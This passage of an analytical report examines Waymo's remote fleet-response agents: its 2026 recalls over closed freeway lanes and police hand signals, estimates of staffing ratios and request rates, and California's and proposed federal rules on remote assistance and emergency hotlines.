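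The lack of collisions is some evidence of safety. The software kept avoiding whatever its sensors detected, even in lanes the cars should not have entered. But a road crew behind a line of cones assumes that no traffic will come through, and some of the crew may be bending over a trench or stepping out from behind a truck.

On November 20 Waymo announced two recalls that it had filed the day before. The one for closed freeway lanes lists the eight incidents up to November 6. Waymo changed its software that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California's statement mentions three cars on November 5 and none on November 9, so the two records may date the same event differently. If the recall report is right, the new fix failed within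 three days. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

### Help that depends on a request

The other November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers adds that the fault was a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Presumably the car moved because it no longer detected anyone signaling it to wait, whereas a person would remember that the officer was still there. Public accounts don't mention a request to fleet response. Waymo had finished updating its cars by November 6.

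A recall in May shows that detecting a hazard doesn't guarantee a request either. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could "slow but not stop", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software had information that should have made it stop and wait, but it might still have driven into the water. Waymo's interim measure, in place on all the affected cars by April 20, was to limit operations more in bad weather and update its maps, according to NHTSA.

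Fleet response can correct a car's mistake only if the software flags its uncertainty and asks for help. As an invented example, suppose a fleet misreads 1,000 scenes in a month. In 950 of them, the software flags uncertainty, sends a question and waits, and agents answer 99 percent correctly, leaving about 10 errors. In the other 50, the software has high confidence in its wrong reading and sends no question. Perfect agents would cut the total from about 60 errors to 50. Getting the software to flag half of those 50 scenes would instead cut the total to about 35. Better agent training and faster connections, which take up much of Waymo's letter to Markey, can reduce only the 10 or so errors that occur after the software asks for help.

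Waymo could have the cars ask the agents for help more often, even when the cars are fairly sure. McNamara wrote that they already do this. But if a car is wrongly 99.9 percent sure that a lane is open, asking would catch the mistake only if the car asked about nearly every lane. That many requests would overwhelm the agents, as happened during the December power cut.

A more promising approach is to send the cars information without waiting for them to request it. Planned construction closures usually appear in a road agency's schedule, so Waymo's staff can block those ramps before any car gets there, which is part of what Waymo promised in June. This depends on somebody having announced the closure and entered it correctly, so it can't work for a traffic break, which the police may start without telling anyone, or for a crew that sets its cones a mile from the scheduled location.

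In those cases, someone or something other than the car's driving software would have to notice the error. Waymo could run a separate automatic check that raises an alarm when, for example, a car is driving on the wrong side of the cones. But this check might make the same mistake if it relies on the same cameras and similar software. Alternatively, people could watch the freeway cars all the time and step in. With about 70 agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars in early 2026, each would have had over 40 cars to watch. Under the British standard, watching and stepping in this way would also count as remote driving, which Waymo says its staff never do.

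A safety driver would very likely have taken the wheel in any of the three cars that headed for the cones on Route 101. Waymo told Newsweek that it will continue testing on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car, according to Paoletto. For now, it has gone back to using safety drivers on freeways, a practice it began to give up in Chandler in 2017.

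## Permanent or shrinking: Waymo's statements, its staffing and the law

Waymo calls its withdrawal from freeways temporary, but it has not said the same of fleet response. It has said that its cars need less remote help per mile. That doesn't mean it will need fewer agents, or that it will one day need none.

### What Waymo has said about the future

At the end of its May 2024 explainer, Waymo wrote that as its software improves, it can handle more ambiguous situations alone and "needs less help". Waymo added that, as in the rest of its operations, "a helpful human is no more than a touch of a button away", so it may have been thinking partly of the staff who talk to passengers. Either way, it expected to keep human helpers even as its cars needed them less often.

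McNamara was more specific in a February 2026 letter to Markey. He wrote that better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, that Waymo expected this to continue, and that staffing levels would "change accordingly". He didn't say whether they would rise or fall, though the statement sounds like a forecast of job cuts. He also wrote that as Waymo expands around the world, it will keep both local and international remote staff to provide round-the-clock operations "that match our scale". In its public summary that day, Waymo likewise said it was investing in an operations team to match its global scale.

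Waymo made no promise to end the role in these three documents, and it gave no end date or target for the number of agents. It also didn't call the role permanent. Waymo seems to expect each car to need less attention while the company keeps a remote staff for as far ahead as it is planning.

Other companies wrote to Markey in similar terms. Tesla said it would "continue to build robust remote assistance operations" as its service grows, and Interiano wrote that Aurora tries to keep improving its remote assistance as its truck fleet expands. These letters are limited evidence of the companies' long-term plans, because the companies had a reason not to discuss job cuts with a senator who had just complained about losing American jobs.

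### Four things that could shrink

The remote role could shrink in how often cars request help, how many agents Waymo needs per car, how many agents it has in total, or what those agents can do. One of these can shrink while another grows. If requests per mile fall by half while the fleet drives three times as far, total requests rise by 50 percent.

| What could shrink | What Waymo has disclosed | Likely direction |
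|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | The rate has fallen "materially", with no figures | Down, by an unknown amount |
| Agents per car | Enough to calculate one agent on duty per 43 cars in February 2026 | Unclear from a single date |
| Total agents | About 70 on duty in February 2026 | Probably up as the fleet grows |
| Agents' powers | New tools for stopped cars, blackouts and work zones | Up |

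McNamara gave no starting point or percentage for the fall in requests per mile, and Waymo, like the other companies Markey asked, keeps the rate secret. The rate has very likely fallen after years of work on the software. But "materially" could mean 20 percent or 95 percent, which would affect staffing very differently.

The rate also depends on when Waymo has its cars request confirmation. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had them do so less often at dark traffic lights, which lowers the rate even if the software handles intersections no better than before.

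The rate of help requests also depends on the mix of roads. If cars requested help every 10 miles on city streets and every 50 miles on freeways, moving 30 percent of the driving from streets to freeways would lower the overall rate by 24 percent with no change in the software. These numbers are invented, but Waymo did open its freeway service to the public three months before McNamara's letter. Taking the cars off freeways in November 2026 would have pushed the rate back up.

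The agents' powers have grown. Waymo has disclosed a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 miles an hour, given its staff a way to mark a region as blacked out, and promised more remote capability for cars that enter work zones. Waymo would have less reason to expand these powers if it expected to abolish the role soon, although each tool also solves an immediate problem.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

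McNamara wrote in his letter that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide "at any given time", including the Event Response Team. Waymo published the same number and said that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. McNamara listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among the confidential information he couldn't share, but the published figures give a ratio of about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. Presumably he meant more detailed ratios, such as those for each city.

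Overall, Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty. That is more than twice the figure for Cruise, which said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. For each of those hours, the fleet drove about 340 miles and provided about 34 rides. Each ride therefore took up about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on duty, including time spent waiting for work and helping cars with nobody in them.

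These are weekly averages. McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff, so it may well have more agents on duty on a Friday evening than before dawn on a Tuesday.

The request rate can't be calculated from these figures alone, because Waymo did not disclose how long an agent spends on a request or how much of a shift agents spend handling requests. If each request takes 30 seconds, an agent who never pauses handles 120 an hour. With 340 miles of driving per agent-hour, that is one request about every 3 miles. If agents are busy only a quarter of the time, it is one about every 11 miles.

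| Agent's time per request | Miles per request if agents are always busy | Miles per request if agents are busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 45 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of nearly 50, so the staffing figure can't establish the request rate. It does set an upper limit for any given handling time. If each request took 30 seconds, agents can't have handled more than about one every 3 miles. The real rate was probably much lower, because a team with no spare time can't reliably answer within seconds.

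Cruise's staff reportedly intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's agents probably did so less often, but the staffing figure doesn't prove it. If they spent 15 seconds on each request and were busy half the time, they would also have handled a request about every 3 miles.

The table includes only requests that take up an agent's time. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If cars resolved nine out of ten before an agent looked at them, and agents handled one every 11 miles, the cars would be sending about one every mile. Some of the 70 agents spend their time on collisions and calls from the police, which leaves fewer to answer the cars' requests, so the true distance between answered requests would be somewhat longer than the table shows.

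### From 3,000 cars to 20,000

Waymo's service has grown a lot since February. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That is nearly as many as its weekly total for the whole country seven months earlier. It also reports that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. If that share rises, each ride will use more of the agents' time even if requests per mile stay the same.

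By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles. At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, Waymo would have needed about 105 agents on duty. To manage with 70, it would have had to cut requests per mile by a third in nine months. The February count doesn't show whether Waymo added agents, cut requests or did some of both.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the same ratio of agents to cars, it would need about 470 agents on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes four or five full-time employees, so Waymo would need roughly 2,000 people in total. To keep the number on duty at 70, it would have to cut requests per mile by 85 percent from the February level, which means halving the rate about every eight months. If it halved the rate only once by then, it would need over 230 agents on duty, more than triple the 70.

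These estimates assume that each car drives as far as it did in February, that requests take as long to handle, and that agents have the same share of spare time. The last assumption may be too pessimistic for ordinary days. Unrelated requests tend to even out, so a larger pool of agents can stay busier without making cars wait. But requests during a power cut have the same cause, so they don't even out.

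The assumption about handling time may be too optimistic. Engineers will probably eliminate the easy, common requests first, leaving agents with the unusual ones. If requests per mile fell by 85 percent but the average request took twice as long, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need 140 agents on duty instead of 70. Agents would also get less routine practice, which might make it harder for them to answer the remaining questions well.

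### Why the role may last

Waymo would save a great deal by needing no safety drivers, but much less by also eliminating its remote agents. In his AI newsletter, Understanding AI, Timothy Lee titled his article on the 70 agents *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. The figure is crucial because a company that needed one remote worker for every two or three cars would still have much of its labor cost, in an office instead of in the cars.

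If an agent costs $30 an hour, including overheads, remote help costs about 88 cents a ride at 34 rides per agent-hour. The actual cost may well be lower, since half the agents work in the Philippines. At $30 an hour, keeping 70 posts filled all year would cost about $18 million, and halving the staff would save about $9 million. One serious accident could easily cost Waymo more than that saving. Kyle Vogt made much the same point about Cruise in 2023.

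With 20,000 cars and the same ratio, the annual bill would exceed $120 million. The cost per ride would be no higher, but the total would justify hiring quite a few engineers to make the cars request help less often. So Waymo has good reason to keep reducing the request rate, but not much reason to insist on reaching zero.

Eliminating remote assistance may also be impossible. *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes it as "necessary infrastructure" and part of a partnership between people and automated vehicles. Miller argues that the range of possible driving situations is effectively infinite, so a company that waited until its software could handle all of them would wait forever. But he also expects each situation that a car resolves to become training data, which makes future interventions unnecessary.

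The two claims are compatible if the remaining situations are numerous but individually rare. If a Waymo met a particular scene once in 10 million miles, the fleet would meet it about every two and a half weeks at February's mileage. With 20,000 cars, and the same mileage per car, it would happen two or three times a week. Even if Waymo's cars no longer needed help with that scene, there would be thousands of others like it. Waymo would still need people available, though perhaps not very many.

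Miller compares remote agents to the dispatchers whom taxi drivers call when they are unsure what to do. The comparison is a good argument against the view that a car that needs advice isn't really driving itself. It is weaker when nobody answers the call, because a taxi driver who can't reach the dispatcher can still get out of an ambulance's way, while a driverless car may not be able to. Miller also criticizes the industry for saying too little about its remote staff, and regulators for being slow to plan for remote assistance as public infrastructure.

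Koopman wrote the day after the February Senate hearing that he supposes companies keep thinking remote assistants "will evaporate any month now". He thinks they were wrong a year earlier and were still wrong. This is his impression of the industry, and he doesn't cite a prediction by Waymo. It doesn't match what Waymo put in writing, where McNamara predicted fewer requests per mile, not the end of the role. Koopman is more persuasive when he argues that if regulators believe remote assistants will soon be gone, they have little reason to settle who is qualified for the work or who is liable for a wrong answer.

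### What California requires now

California has required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator since its 2018 rules, summarized in PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted much more detailed rules in April 2026. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that its cars have a link through which they can "seek and receive remote operations support, as applicable". It must also continuously monitor the link and each car's status, using a redundant communications network.

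The phrase "as applicable" matters because "remote operations support" also includes customer support and dispatching, so a company could probably comply even if its cars never sent an agent a question about cones or school buses. The rules on remote assistants in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also cover commercial services, but they apply only to companies that choose to use such assistants.

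The duties to police and firefighters are stricter. Since July 1, 2026, companies that run driverless cars of Waymo's size have had to certify that:

- they have an emergency telephone line at all hours when a car is on a public road, and remote staff who know the car's situation pick up within 30 seconds;
- an officer standing near a car can reach those staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device;
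- the staff can immobilize the car, let an officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs;
- the company will direct its fleet to avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials.

Software might handle the last of these alone, but the other three require people. Even if Waymo's cars never needed advice, the company would have to keep a remote staff to operate in California. That staff could be fairly small on an ordinary day. Even during the December power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline only 31 times in about five hours, though meeting a 30-second limit would have required far more people than Waymo had answering those calls. The law therefore requires Waymo to keep people like those on the Event Response Team, but not the agents who answer routine questions.

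The DMV's rules also give remote assistants more than an advisory role. An assistant must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. The DMV's definition of a remote assistant excludes remote driving, so the agency evidently doesn't consider this driving, presumably because the assistant orders the stop and the software does the braking. But the software must carry out the order, or the assistant wouldn't have the ability that the rule requires.

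The DMV sets no fixed ratio of assistants to cars, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants it needs at any given time. Assistants need training for each type of request and a valid driver's license, though the rule doesn't say the license must be American. The requirements for remote drivers are stricter. The company must identify each of them to the DMV, and each needs a permit, three years with a valid license and a good driving record. These requirements give Waymo another reason to have its remote staff advise the cars rather than drive them.

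The DMV can also get information that Markey couldn't. A company applying for a driverless permit must describe the average and maximum delay between its cars and its remote assistants, whereas McNamara gave Markey only the medians. It must also submit photographs of the controls its remote staff use, such as keyboards, joysticks or steering wheels. The photographs can help the DMV check whether remote staff have a steering wheel, but they can't show how good the staff's advice is.

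### Enough agents for the worst hour

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed a law that addresses the weakness the power cut exposed. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote it, originally wanted a fixed staffing ratio. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment changed the minimum from one remote worker for every three passenger cars to one for every five. For Waymo's whole February fleet, the first ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty and the second 600, instead of 70. At the assumed $30 an hour, remote help would have cost about $12.60 a ride under the first ratio and $7.60 under the second.

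A fixed ratio would have been a poor way to improve safety because it ignores how often the cars need help. A company whose cars needed help ten times as often as a rival's could have met the ratio with the same number of staff for a fleet of the same size. The ratio might have protected jobs, though. Senator Dave Cortese's office, in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, names the service workers' union SEIU California as the bill's sponsor. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill would contradict existing law and the rules the DMV was about to finish.

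The final law sets no ratio. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies, from July 1, 2028, to secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at one time. They must also have enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests their support. The law makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars.

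Read literally, this would force Waymo to staff for its worst hour. In the invented example of a 400-car fleet in a power cut, it would need far more than the five agents who were enough for an ordinary day. But companies set the maximum communications capacity through their own planning, and the law doesn't define "immediately" in seconds. Its effect will depend largely on how strictly California enforces it.

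Waymo could also comply by having its cars send fewer requests. That would be fine if the software no longer needed the answers but bad if Waymo were removing useful checks because it couldn't staff them, and the public would have trouble telling which was happening. Under the law, companies must give the DMV quarterly data on emergencies, immobilized cars and the response times of the technicians they send to the scene. The legislature's summary of that data doesn't include routine requests from cars to remote agents, so the request rate may well stay secret after 2028.

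The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States and to hold a license valid in California. Yet the legislature states in the law's findings that people "providing remote input" must also be in the country, to reduce delay. Waymo can apparently keep its agents in the Philippines under the operative text, but its critics could cite the findings to argue for tightening the law.

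### The Mullin bill

In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district is south of San Francisco, proposed similar emergency duties nationwide. The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give companies 90 days after enactment to set up a hotline for emergency responders. They would have to keep it open at all times, answer within 30 seconds, and let callers coordinate with "remote human personnel".

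The bill defines these as people outside the car who know its situation and have "the ability to move, direct, or immobilize" it, either on their own or on a responder's instructions. It doesn't distinguish between remote assistants and remote drivers. A firefighter probably cares most about whether the person on the phone can get the car moved or stopped.

After 180 days, driverless cars would have two minutes to obey an official notice to avoid an area. A notice could last up to 72 hours, and officials could renew it. Companies would also have to write a guide for emergency responders covering collisions, disasters and "unplanned stoppage events". The last category includes a car that stops in a traffic lane because of its automated system and can't continue without remote help. A Waymo that had to wait for an agent's answer at a dark traffic light would presumably count.

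The Secretary of Transportation would have two years to turn these procedures into a national standard, and companies would generally have one more year to meet it. The bill doesn't set a ratio of agents to cars or require companies to publish how often cars request help. Under the bill, as in California, companies would have to keep the people who deal with emergencies.

Waymo supported the bill, saying that minimum guidelines would give the industry and public safety agencies "a consistent framework", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said many of the measures were already in place in his city, so the bill would change little for Waymo there. One national standard would also be easier to follow than a different one in every state. Still, a company that planned to run its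 cars without any remote staff would be unlikely to support a federal requirement to keep people available at all hours.

The bill will impose no duties unless it becomes law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, Mullin or someone else will have to introduce it again.
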